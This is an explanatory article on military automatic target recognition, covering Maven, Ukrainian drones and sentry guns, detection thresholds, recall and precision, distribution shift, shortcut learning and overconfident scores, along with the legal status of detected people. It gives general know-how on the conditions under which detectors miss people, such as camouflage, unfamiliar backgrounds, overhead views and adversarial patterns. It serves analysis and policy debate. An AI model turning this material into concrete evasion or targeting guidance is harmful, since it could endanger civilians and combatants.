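# How military target-recognition AI depends on its training data, and how adversaries can exploit its failure to recognise people

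## How target-recognition software finds objects in an image

Target-recognition software, also called automatic target recognition (ATR) or automatic target detection and recognition, finds and labels objects of military interest, such as vehicles, aircraft or people, in sensor data. Radar operators in the Second World War listened to the returning signal as sound and learned to tell what had reflected it. Later systems compared features of the signal with a library of known targets. Current systems that work on images mostly use neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that learn from examples people have labelled. These systems do worse on things their examples did not show. An adversary can exploit this by looking unfamiliar or by tampering with the examples, and can also display a printed pattern computed to make the software fail.

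### Where militaries use it

One use is sorting surveillance video. Drones film far more than analysts can watch, so software goes through the frames and marks the ones with objects of interest. The best-known programme is Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, as Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) recounts. The software company Palantir took over. The vision models in the resulting platform, the Maven Smart System, were trained on millions of labelled images. They outline possible targets in yellow on the operator's screen for a person to check, which is called cueing. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

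Maven has since grown beyond video and now combines object detection from drone footage with satellite imagery, troop records and supply data, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. Every Marine Corps command has been able to get accounts since 1 October 2026. A Pentagon official said Maven had over 100,000 users in September, up from about 50,000 in January, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. A March 2026 memo had ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, with a permanent place in the budget, by the end of that September. Officials also credit Maven with helping them identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 campaign, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. These figures measure use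 and don't show how often the vision models are right, since someone logged in to Maven may be reading a supply table or an intelligence report.

Target recognition also guides munitions in their last seconds of flight, and the clearest examples come from the war in Ukraine. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small attack drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. A pilot flew it by hand, picked out an old car on a dirt road, and let go of the stick when a red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on. The onboard computer can fly the last 500 metres alone, so the drone is hard to stop by jamming its radio link. Its neural network learned from hours of combat footage, and the head of the test team said it recognises vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects.

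Another Ukrainian drone, the Hornet, relies more on its software. Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area over 100 miles away, and they then find and track Russian military targets themselves, according to experts whom Teslova (2026) cites from the BBC in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*. The Hornet's recognition software therefore determines what the drone attacks, whereas the Lupynis's software only has to keep tracking a target that a person has already looked at.

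There is some dispute about how far this has gone. Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says drones that can work with little or no human intervention still fall short of their promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. Her view is compatible with the Hornet reports, because finding a lorry on a supply road is a much narrower job than running a mission.

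### From sensor to decision

These systems all follow much the same steps, which one invented video frame can illustrate. Suppose a drone camera films a dirt road with a truck on it, one person standing in the open, another half hidden behind a branch, and a large upright rock.

The sensor turns the scene into a grid of numbers. A common video format has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, or about two million, each with a value for red, green and blue. A small onboard computer may not process that many quickly enough, so developers often have the software shrink the frame first. Shrinking loses detail. If the frame's height and width are halved, a person who was ten pixels tall is now five pixels tall.

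The grid then goes to the detector, the model that marks where objects are. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, splits the detector's work into two tasks, first drawing a box round each object and then classifying what is in the box. Many fast detectors do both in one pass. Either way, the output is a list of candidate boxes, each with four numbers for its position and size and a confidence score for each class the detector was trained to recognise. The raw list can contain thousands of candidates, most with scores near zero, and usually includes several boxes on the same object. A clean-up step reduces these duplicates to one box.

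The detector can only assign labels from a fixed list of classes. If the list includes "truck" and "person" but not "donkey", the detector either reports nothing for a donkey in the image or gives it one of the listed labels.

After the clean-up, suppose four candidates remain:

- truck, 0.91
- person (the one in the open), 0.62
- person (in fact the rock), 0.41
- person (the one behind the branch), 0.34

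The software then discards every candidate that scores below a confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the truck and the first person and correctly removes the rock, but it also removes the second person, who is hidden. A threshold of 0.3 also keeps the rock and the hidden person. No threshold can keep the hidden person and remove the rock, because the rock has the higher score. The people who set the threshold therefore have to decide whether they would rather miss the person or keep the rock. A score of 0.62 does not mean a 62 per cent chance of being right unless someone has checked the scores against outcomes and corrected them.

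The software labels each surviving candidate with its highest-scoring class and passes it to a tracker, which links boxes between frames so that the truck in frame 200 counts as the same truck as in frame 199. Tracking compensates for some of the detector's failures. When a person passes behind a tree for half a second, the tracker can keep estimating the person's position and pick them up on the other side. However, it needs either a first box from the detector or a selection by hand, as in the Lupynis test.

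A person or another program makes the final decision. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets, according to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). In a drone that searches alone, the decision may just be a rule that somebody set before launch, such as steering towards any track with a particular label and a score above a set value.

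### How a detector learns

Training begins with slow manual work. Annotators draw a rectangle round every object of interest in each image and assign each object a class. Ukraine has more than five million annotated frames on one platform, according to OBOZ.UA's *Украина объединит две оборонные платформы для перехвата дронов* (2026).

The detector's parameters start out random, or come from a network that someone trained earlier on other pictures. Then a cycle begins. The detector takes a training image and produces its boxes and scores, and a formula known as the loss function compares these with the annotator's boxes and turns the mistakes into one number. In outline:

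loss = error in the position of boxes + error in their classes + penalty for boxes where the annotator marked nothing

The training program calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of training images. Developers then test the trained software on labelled images that they kept out of training.

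The detector identifies people by whatever mixture of edges, shapes, shading and surroundings lowered the loss during training, rather than by a written rule about two legs or a head above shoulders. This mixture is spread across millions of parameters, so a developer cannot simply read it. Training also does not separate the features that make something a person from those that tend to appear alongside people. If nearly everyone in the training images stood upright on open ground, both the posture and the ground may have become part of the pattern.

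The military analyst Oleksii Hetman gives a simpler explanation in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, saying that the drone compares camera images with examples uploaded earlier. That describes older systems with a library of targets better than it describes a neural network. A trained detector stores only its parameters, so nobody can search it for a picture of, say, a man lying under a blanket. Testers have to run it on such images to find out whether it recognises him.

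### Visible light, infrared and radar

What an image shows depends on the sensor. An ordinary camera records reflected light, so it needs daylight or a lamp. It captures colour and fine texture, but smoke and fog block its view, and paint or cloth of the right colour can hide an object from it.

A thermal infrared camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so it works at night. A person on cold ground appears as a bright shape with little detail inside it. The contrast depends on the difference in temperature. On a hot afternoon, when the ground is about as warm as skin and clothing, or warmer, the shape can fade into the background or appear darker than it.

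Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo, and it works in darkness and through cloud. A radar image looks little like a photograph. Metal edges and corners appear as bright points against a speckled background, and the same vehicle can look quite different after turning a few degrees. People are hard to pick out in these images because they return a weak echo. However, radar can also measure motion, and a walker's moving limbs leave a pattern in the signal.

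A detector trained on colour photographs learns patterns of colour and texture, many of which are absent from thermal or radar images, so developers generally need labelled images from each kind of sensor.

### Detection, recognition and identification

Militaries distinguish three levels of knowing what is in an image. Detection means finding that something is there. Recognition means determining its class, such as a person or a truck. Identification means determining which one it is, or whose.

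How much the software can tell about a person depends partly on distance. If a camera has the 1,920-pixel width mentioned above and a 60-degree field of view, one pixel covers about 60 centimetres at 1,000 metres. A person 1.7 metres tall standing in the middle of the picture is then roughly three pixels tall, which may be enough for detection if the person moves or stands out from the ground. At 300 metres the person is nine or ten pixels tall, and it becomes possible, but not reliable, to recognise that this is probably a person and not a fence post. At 30 metres the person is nearly a hundred pixels tall, and an armband ten centimetres wide covers five or six of them, which may be enough to tell which side the person is on. The face is still only about eight pixels across, far too few to identify the person by name.

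In machine learning, a detector gives a box and a class together, so it does detection and recognition at once. A figure that is visible as a speck but too small to classify tends to get a low score. The threshold then removes it, so the screen shows nothing even though the sensor recorded the figure.

### Counting the errors

Russia has also begun to use strike drones with AI against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, and Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, says automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, as cited in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). Such errors are either misses, where the software does not report a real object, or false alarms, where it reports an object that is not there.

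Two ratios describe them. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are right:

recall = correct reports / (correct reports + misses)

precision = correct reports / (correct reports + false alarms)

Say a set of test images contains ten people. One detector, run at three thresholds, might give these results:

| Threshold | Reports | Correct | False alarms | Misses | Recall | Precision |
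|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 67% |

Every row describes the same detector. A maker who quoted only the precision in the first row could call it perfect, though it missed six people out of ten. A low false-alarm rate can also mislead, because one false alarm in every thousand frames comes to 90 an hour at 25 frames a second.

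Whether a detection counts as correct also depends on where the software places the box. Testers usually divide the area where the reported box and the true box overlap by the total area the two cover together, and they often accept a result of 0.5 or more.

To avoid choosing one threshold, researchers mostly publish mean average precision (mAP). For each class, they multiply the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there and add the results to get an average precision. With the three rows above, that is 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.67, or about 0.68 (a real calculation uses every score in the list, not three). The two people the detector never found add nothing. The mAP is the mean over all classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some versions also average over stricter requirements for box placement, which lowers the result. Two mAP figures are therefore comparable only if the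 testers used the same version and the same images.

Averaging over classes can hide poor performance on one of them. If this detector reached an average precision of 0.90 on trucks, its mAP over the two classes would be a respectable 0.79, even though it misses four people in ten at the middle threshold.

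## Why a person must be detected before anything is decided about them

A detector that misses people passes the loss on to every program that works after it. Those programs start from the detector's list of boxes, and they do not search the image again for anyone the list leaves out. The argument that detection comes first has four steps:

1. The programs that label, track and decide work only on what the detector reports.
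2. A person whom the detector does not report has no box, and so gets no label, no track and no decision.
3. Better labelling, tracking or decision rules therefore do nothing for that person.
4. No alert shows that anything went wrong, because in the software's output an unreported person looks the same as empty ground.

Misses are much harder to find than false alarms because the system draws no box around a person it misses. If a false alarm puts a box around a rock, anyone who looks at the screen can see the mistake. To count misses, somebody has to mark every person in the raw video, or run a test in which the testers already know how many people were there.

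Suppose 100 people are in view. The detector reports 80 of them, and a second program then sorts those 80 into armed and unarmed and gets 90 per cent of them right. The system handles 72 people correctly:

0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| System | People detected | Share of those labelled correctly | People handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 80 | 90% | 72 |
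| With a perfect labeller | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| With half as many misses | 90 | 90% | 81 |
| With no misses | 100 | 90% | 90 |

Halving the misses helps slightly more than removing every labelling error. Developers would not see this in the labeller's test results, since they can test it on people who already have boxes and truthfully report 90 per cent. The last two rows are a little optimistic, because the extra people a better detector finds are probably the small and half-hidden ones, and the labeller is likely to do worse on them.

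The example also gives each person only one chance of detection, whereas video gives many, though these chances are not independent. If they were, a detector with an 80 per cent chance of spotting someone in each frame would miss them in five frames running only about once in 3,000 times. In practice, a man lying under a hedge looks nearly the same in the fifth frame as in the first, so software that misses him once will probably keep missing him until he or the camera moves.

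### Where the argument fails or weakens

Some weapons skip the first step because they don't have to recognise a person. The simplest is a munition that flies to a set of coordinates and hits whoever is there, whether or not any software has detected them. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguishes munitions of this kind from those that home on a target's heat or radar signature.

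The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 civilians, seems to have been a failure of this kind. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the strike to faulty historical data and calls it a human error, but adds that AI tools almost certainly played some part in preparing it. If that is right, even a detector with perfect recall would not have corrected the bad record unless somebody had run it on new images of the site and acted on the result.

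A tracker that follows a target chosen by a human is another exception. Machine vision lets a drone store an image of a target and stay on it as it moves, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The software doesn't need to classify the target, so it can follow a person without a label for people. The Lupynis drone worked this way in its test on an old car.

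The Hornet may search for targets on its own, but the broadcaster RFE/RL also describes a "choose-and-forget" sequence in which an operator picks an object and the drone then attacks it. If AI has already flagged that object, the operator still makes the final choice, but the detector has influenced which objects the operator considers, and a truck it hasn't flagged is easier to overlook.

Other weapons look for vehicles and do not detect the people inside. According to SIPRI, the British Brimstone missile can search an area for armoured vehicles, and it reportedly uses high-resolution radar images to reject buses, cars and buildings. It must detect a tank before attacking it, but it can kill the crew without detecting them. Civilians in a vehicle can be killed the same way. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red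 Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a weapon set to attack utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed, which may also attack a similar truck full of people fleeing. The failure to detect those people would not count as a miss, because the software was not designed to look for people.

The ICRC paper counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because they apply force in response to a sensor, without a further human decision. A mine has no camera, but its sensor, which may respond to weight, heat or movement, must still detect a person before that person can set it off. However, a pressure plate is not trained on labelled images, and a printed pattern computed to defeat an image detector has no effect on it.

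For a system like Maven, the most important exception is a human watching the same video, who may notice someone the software missed. How much this helps depends on how well people watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes a case from Maven's early years in which five people stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the programme, says Maven later began to detect people whom human screeners had missed.

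Her account supports using both the software and an operator, because together they miss only the people whom neither finds. If an operator found half of the 20 people missed in the example above, detection would rise from 80 to 90 per cent. The real gain is probably smaller, since distance, shade and foliage make people hard for both to find. There is no gain in recall if the operator looks only at the boxes drawn by the software, because the missed people are outside them.

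### An escaped attacker or an uncounted civilian

The consequences of a miss depend on what the software is used for. If it guards a border or a base, a missed attacker gets through, as US Marines did in one trial of a detector. South Korea hoped that electronic sensors would replace some guards along the demilitarised zone that separates it from North Korea. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) reports that, after a year-long test, the sensors proved unable to detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross. This is weak evidence about today's image detectors, because the source is a short news item without figures and the failure it describes came from the sensors themselves.

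Failing to detect a civilian near a target creates a different danger. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker therefore has to estimate that harm beforehand, counting civilians who are likely to be in or near the target. RUSI lists both spotting people and estimating collateral damage among Maven's functions. Where a detector's count is used in such an estimate, each missed civilian makes the expected harm look smaller than it is.

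Suppose five civilians are near a target and the detector has a recall of 80 per cent. It will detect four of them on average and, if the misses are independent, all five only about one time in three. An analyst who knows the recall can correct for this by dividing the count by 0.8, which turns four into five, but a count of zero stays zero. The detector will miss a civilian standing alone one time in five, and the strike will then appear to endanger nobody.

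These two dangers affect where to set the confidence threshold. A low threshold is the cautious choice when the detector is used to count civilians, since mistaking a rock for a person leads only to a second look or a delayed strike. But a weapon that fires at people by itself would fire at more doubtful shapes if its threshold were low, and it would not fire at a person it failed to detect. A detector used for both purposes would need two thresholds, and the people who set them would have to know which purpose each report served.

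### Why detection does not settle legal status

Detecting a person is necessary for deciding whether to attack or protect them individually, but it is far from sufficient, because the label "person" covers both people a force may attack and people it may not. Under the principle of distinction, a force may attack combatants, but it may attack civilians only while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. It also may not attack fighters who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because they are wounded, sick or surrendering. Another SIPRI report also lists parachuting pilots and military medical and religious personnel as protected.

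Adding a class called "soldier" would help less than it seems to. A detector with that class would mark people who resemble the ones annotators labelled as soldiers, and a wounded soldier may resemble them too. The ICRC paper gives several cases in which appearance does not decide the matter:

- A civilian steals weapons from a military base. If he wants to sell them for himself, he keeps his protection. If he is taking them to help the other side, he loses it for as long as he takes part. A camera would record the same theft.
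- One soldier puts down a rifle and raises his hands, while another is about to shoulder a rifle and fire. The movements may look much alike once a sensor has reduced them to numbers.
- Someone waves a white flag. France and Belgium take this as surrender, but the United States and Canada take it as a request to talk.
- A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently because of the pain, or move towards the enemy to get medical care.

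A person's status can change in seconds, so a judgement that was right when a drone selected someone may be wrong by the time the drone reaches them. Additional Protocol I, a treaty on the protection of war victims, requires attackers to presume that someone is a civilian when in doubt. A detector's confidence score does not measure that doubt, and can be 0.99 for "person" even when nobody knows whose side the person is on.

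Fighters without uniforms make this even harder. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) points out that software meant to find them must rely on assumptions about hostile behaviour, functions and characteristics, because the usual visual cues are missing. This raises the risk of misidentifying civilians who behave in the same way.

The ICRC wants a treaty ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and it has chosen examples that support one. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. SIPRI records an opposing argument that in some places, such as the DMZ, a sentry gun could lawfully fire by itself if there is good reason to expect no civilians and the circumstances make the force proportionate.

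That argument relies on location to determine whether a person is an enemy, which the detector cannot do. According to Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, the engineers of one South Korean sentry gun programmed it to treat every human in the DMZ as an enemy. They reasoned that no civilians live there and most North Korean refugees leave through China. Manson has heard a similar argument about the Western Pacific, that if civilian ships have had time to leave an area of sea, it may be enough for an algorithm to detect that something is there.

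A person's location helps show whether they are a civilian, but it cannot show that an enemy has been wounded or wants to surrender. It also helps only if the area really is empty of civilians. StrategyPage named refugees among the people the border sensors failed to detect, so South Korea evidently expected some civilians to cross.

The status of military equipment is easier to judge than that of a person. In the ICRC working paper's example, a tank remains a military objective whatever its crew is doing, whereas a bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the afternoon. It therefore matters whether a weapon's software detects people or vehicles.

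### Which systems detect people

Sentry guns are the best-documented weapons that detect people. SIPRI found three models in 2017: the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II from South Korea, and Israel's Sentry Tech, which the Israeli armed forces used along the border with Gaza. All three combined ordinary and infrared cameras. The Super aEgis II could supposedly detect and lock on to a human-sized target up to 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. These maximum distances don't show what share of people the gun would detect at those ranges.

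The guns recognised targets mainly by heat and movement, so they could not tell a civilian from a soldier. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes additional pattern-recognition software in the SGR-A1 that separated humans from animals and other objects. The gun could reportedly also recognise raised arms as surrender. The maker of the Super aEgis II was working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform. Even if these functions worked as described, they covered only a few of the signs that someone is protected, and a wounded man may be unable to raise his arms.

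Accounts differ on whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. Its maker, Samsung Techwin, said it could not, but Velez-Green cites several reports that it could select and attack targets with an operator standing by to stop it. He concludes that outsiders cannot be sure. The Super aEgis II had a fully autonomous mode, but prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. Its maker then added modes that kept a person involved. It said every customer had chosen the mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the command to fire.

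It is also unclear where the SGR-A1 stood. SIPRI says that the army never fielded it in the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there, and that it was out of service by 2017. Velez-Green, writing two years earlier, cites reports of tests in the zone in 2010 and of several working units. Army Technology places a trial at a guard post on the southern side of the buffer zone. The accounts may differ because some writers counted that post as part of the DMZ and others did not.

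In normal use, these guns alerted a command centre when they detected someone, and an operator then took over. The operator could speak to the person, watch their reaction and decide whether to shoot. This puts human judgement where the law requires it, but only after a detection. If the gun failed to detect someone, it would not have sent an alert, and an operator waiting for one would have had no reason to look.

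The evidence on drones that find people is much weaker. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (2026) cites a Forces News report that Ukrainian drones can lock onto vehicles or personnel in the last few hundred metres and keep going through jamming. But a lock on a soldier does not show that the software found him, since a pilot may have picked him out first.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that ten drones cut their communications link near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers with no human approving the attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones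 to kill Russian soldiers*. The United Nations and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons when they renewed their call for rules in August 2026, according to the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). If the test happened, the drones must have detected people, but the number of kills doesn't show how many soldiers they flew past.

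Russian military sources also claim that Ukrainian drones steer towards facial contours and body heat. Litnarovych reports in *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces* that nobody has independently verified this. Homing on body heat is plausible for a drone with a thermal camera. Locking onto faces is less plausible, except at very close range, because faces cover so few pixels.

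There is better evidence for drones that look for equipment. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Ukraine's long-range strike drones analyse live video in the last phase of flight to identify military equipment. Attacks with drones such as the Hornet have destroyed trucks. These successes are weak evidence of how often similar software would find a person. An eight-metre truck is nearly five times as long as a standing person is tall, so from the side it covers far more pixels than a person at the same distance.

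## What it means for a detector to depend on its training data

A detector's performance depends on what appeared in its training images and how often. Its success with trucks would therefore be a poor guide to its success with people, even if the two were the same size. Researchers call the mix of scenes, objects, sensors and viewpoints in the training images the training distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between that mix and what the system encounters in use.

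### What training achieves

Training lowers the detector's average loss over the training images. If those images are a large and representative sample of the training distribution, the detector should also make few errors, on average, on new images from that distribution. Training gives no assurance about images from anywhere else. It also doesn't ensure good performance on every part of the training distribution, because the average error can be low even when the error on one part is high.

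Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of people in desert scenes and 60 per cent in snow, and 95 per cent of the people in the test images are in the desert. Its overall recall is then:

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%

If an army uses this detector only in snow, its recall is 60 per cent. The detector hasn't changed, but the desert scenes no longer count towards the average. Out of every 1,000 people in view, it would miss 400 in snow, compared with about 68 in the test set's mix of scenes.

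The average also gives developers little reason to work on snow. Raising recall there from 60 to 80 per cent would add one point to the test result, and so would raising desert recall from 95 to just over 96. The testers may not have a good estimate of snow recall either. If their set contains 1,000 people, only 50 of them are in snow, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way.

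### A bound on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, worked out how much worse a model can do when its inputs come from a new source, or domain. Their result applies to models that sort inputs into two classes, such as "person" and "not a person":

error in use ≤ error in the training domain + distance between the domains + error of the best single model for both

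In symbols:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here *h* is the trained model, *S* is the source (training) domain, and *T* is the target domain, which in this field means the place of use. The error ε is the share of inputs the model mislabels.

Two models that the developers' method could have produced can disagree at different rates on desert images and snow images. Half of the distance *d* is the largest gap between those rates for any such pair. Suppose one model finds people by their outline and another by their contrast with pale ground. If they disagree on 2 per cent of the desert images and 30 per cent of the snow images, half of *d* is at least 0.28. Training on desert images does almost nothing to determine which of these two models results.

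The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single model could reach on the two domains, added together. It is high when inputs that look alike need different labels in each domain. In thermal video, a small warm blob might nearly always be a person on one front and a sun-warmed stump on another. A model given only the blob cannot label it correctly on both fronts.

If the training-domain error is 5 per cent, half the distance is 0.28 and λ is 0.04, the upper bound on the error in use is 37 per cent, though the real error may be far lower. Calculating λ before deployment requires labelled images from the place of use, and estimating the distance requires at least unlabelled ones. The bound also ignores how well the detector places boxes, which is half of its job. It is more useful for showing what can go wrong than for predicting recall.

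Much of the research on distribution shift tries to reduce these terms. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Dutch and Swedish defence research agencies, divides most methods into two groups. Diversification adds variety to the training images so that the conditions of use are more likely to fall within their range. Alignment tries to reduce the distance by training the network to compute similar internal features for different domains. However, the review cites an argument that features can match while their relationship to the correct labels still differs between domains, in which case reducing the distance would leave λ high.

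The reviewers do not think diversification can guarantee good performance either, since developers cannot anticipate every variation that real images will contain.

### Quantity and coverage

An hour of drone video at 25 frames a second contains 90,000 frames. Annotators could label all of them and still have only the same few people on the same ground in the same light. More images of this kind bring the model's error on similar scenes closer to the lowest it can reach, but they don't make the training data any more like the place where the detector will be used.

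The size of a dataset is therefore weak evidence about its coverage. Ukraine's five million annotated frames would amount to only 56 hours of video if they were consecutive. They almost certainly come from many flights, but the total doesn't show how many contain snow or a person lying down.

Training data also has to cover combinations of conditions. Five backgrounds, four viewpoints, three sensors and six postures make 360 combinations. A collection can include each of these conditions and still have no thermal image, taken from above, of someone crawling through snow.

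The argument for using more data is that very large collections usually also cover a wider variety of images. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite evidence that larger and more diverse training sets improved image classifiers both inside and outside their training domain. They also report that one family of detectors did well on unfamiliar images after training on massive datasets, but much worse after training on smaller ones. But even the largest models perform worse on unfamiliar images, especially in specialised fields such as the military, where representative images are expensive or impossible to get.

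### What can change between training and use

The same person can look different when the background changes. The edges and contrasts around a person in green jungle differ from those in yellow dust, and snow can make a dark figure clearer but hide one in white.

A change of viewpoint alters a person's outline. From the side, a standing person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide shows an area of at most 0.85 square metres. From directly above, only the head and shoulders show, perhaps 0.15 square metres, so at the same distance the person covers less than a fifth as many pixels and appears as a compact blob instead of a tall shape.

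Sensors differ in resolution, noise and the wavelengths they record. Even when the sensor stays the same, something can obstruct its view. Katrina Manson told The Wire China that some of Maven's models run on video from boats with a single camera, where a drop of ocean spray can interrupt tracking.

Finally, the objects can look different from the training examples. Manson said Maven's models could not tell intact tanks in Ukraine from those with their turrets blown off, so they were no use for assessing battle damage. People vary more than tanks because they crouch, carry things and change their clothes, and they also hide. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged, according to an article on the Air Force Times website.

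Real deployments usually change several conditions at once, which makes it hard to say why a detector failed. With simulated images, as Hofmeijer and colleagues explain, testers can vary the background or the weather while keeping everything else fixed, and attribute any drop in performance to that one change. How well the result applies to real images depends on how realistic the simulation is.

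### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a cue, commonly the background, that works in the training images but does not define the object. If nearly every person in the training images is a dark figure on pale sand, detecting dark things on pale sand lowers the loss almost as much as detecting people.

A toy detector with just two cues shows the effect. It adds 1.5 points for a human outline and 2.5 for contrast with the ground, subtracts 2, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

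score = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

The table gives its results. The last object has twice the contrast of anything in the training images.

| Object in view | Outline | Contrast | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on pale sand | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Person against dark jungle | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Dark rock on pale sand | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Black rock on fresh snow | 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.95 |

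At a threshold of 0.5, this detector misses the person in the jungle and reports both rocks as people. A real network combines millions of numbers, but it can fail in the same way. One shortcut can cause both misses and false alarms. An ordinary test would not reveal this if the test images came from the same desert and had few rocks in them.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) describe software that recognised cows on alpine pasture but often failed to recognise them on a beach. They also tested models on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. The models did well on new pictures from cameras used in training and much worse on pictures from new locations. The drop was larger for naming the species than for finding the animal, which suggests that detection may lose less accuracy than classification when only the background changes.

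Work on detectors also provides some evidence about backgrounds. One group that Hofmeijer and colleagues cite tried to align whole images from different domains and gained little. The group attributed this to objects filling only a small part of each image, so that the background dominates the comparison. Building training pictures from pieces of several images is a partial remedy, because it weakens the link between an object and its usual surroundings.

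If a detector's recall drops against a new background, it may have learned a shortcut, or people may be harder to see there. A man in green clothes, for example, is harder for anyone to see in a jungle than on sand. To separate the two explanations, testers could paste the same figures onto both backgrounds and adjust them to have equal contrast. If recall still fell, the background itself would be the likely cause.

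### The Air Force test

The most quoted military example of distribution shift is a US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that Major General Daniel Simpson described the test in December 2021. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) also picked up the story.

The program performed well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this second task, though it indicated 90 per cent confidence in its answers. He blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

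The story fits the theory well, but it is weak evidence. It consists of an official's remarks, which gave a rough figure without defining accuracy or stating the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the story doesn't show how much each change reduced accuracy. The targets were missiles, so the result doesn't show how accurately the system would detect people. Air Force Times later described the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One described a test.

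Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator cited by Defense One, calls software brittle when it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. In her view, this happens when the training data contain too much from one sensor or vantage point and too little from others.

### Why a wrong answer can come with high confidence

A detector's scores are calibrated if they match how often the detector is right. Out of 100 reports with a score of 0.9, about 90 should be correct. One way to read Simpson's remark is that the Air Force program gave its answers an average score of 0.9, but only about 25 in 100 were correct.

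The black rock in the table shows how this can happen. It scores 0.95, higher than the real person on sand, because it has a lot of the cue that the toy detector relies on most. The formula turns a large sum into a high score and has no term for how unfamiliar the image is. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that a common kind of neural network similarly gives scores close to certainty far enough from the training data, in almost any direction.

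Training also contributes to overconfidence. Even when a network already labels a training image correctly, raising its score for that label from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores up. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks were often overconfident even on ordinary test images.

Developers can correct a detector's confidence scores, but the correction is reliable only for images like the ones they checked. If they adjust the scores so that detections scored 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time in desert images, detections with the same score may be correct much less often in snow.

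Overconfidence weakens two safeguards. An operator who checks only the low-scoring reports will miss the confident errors. Raising the confidence threshold won't remove those errors either, but it will discard more of the middling-scoring reports of real people. In the toy example, a threshold of 0.9 would discard the report of the person on the sand and keep the report of the black rock.

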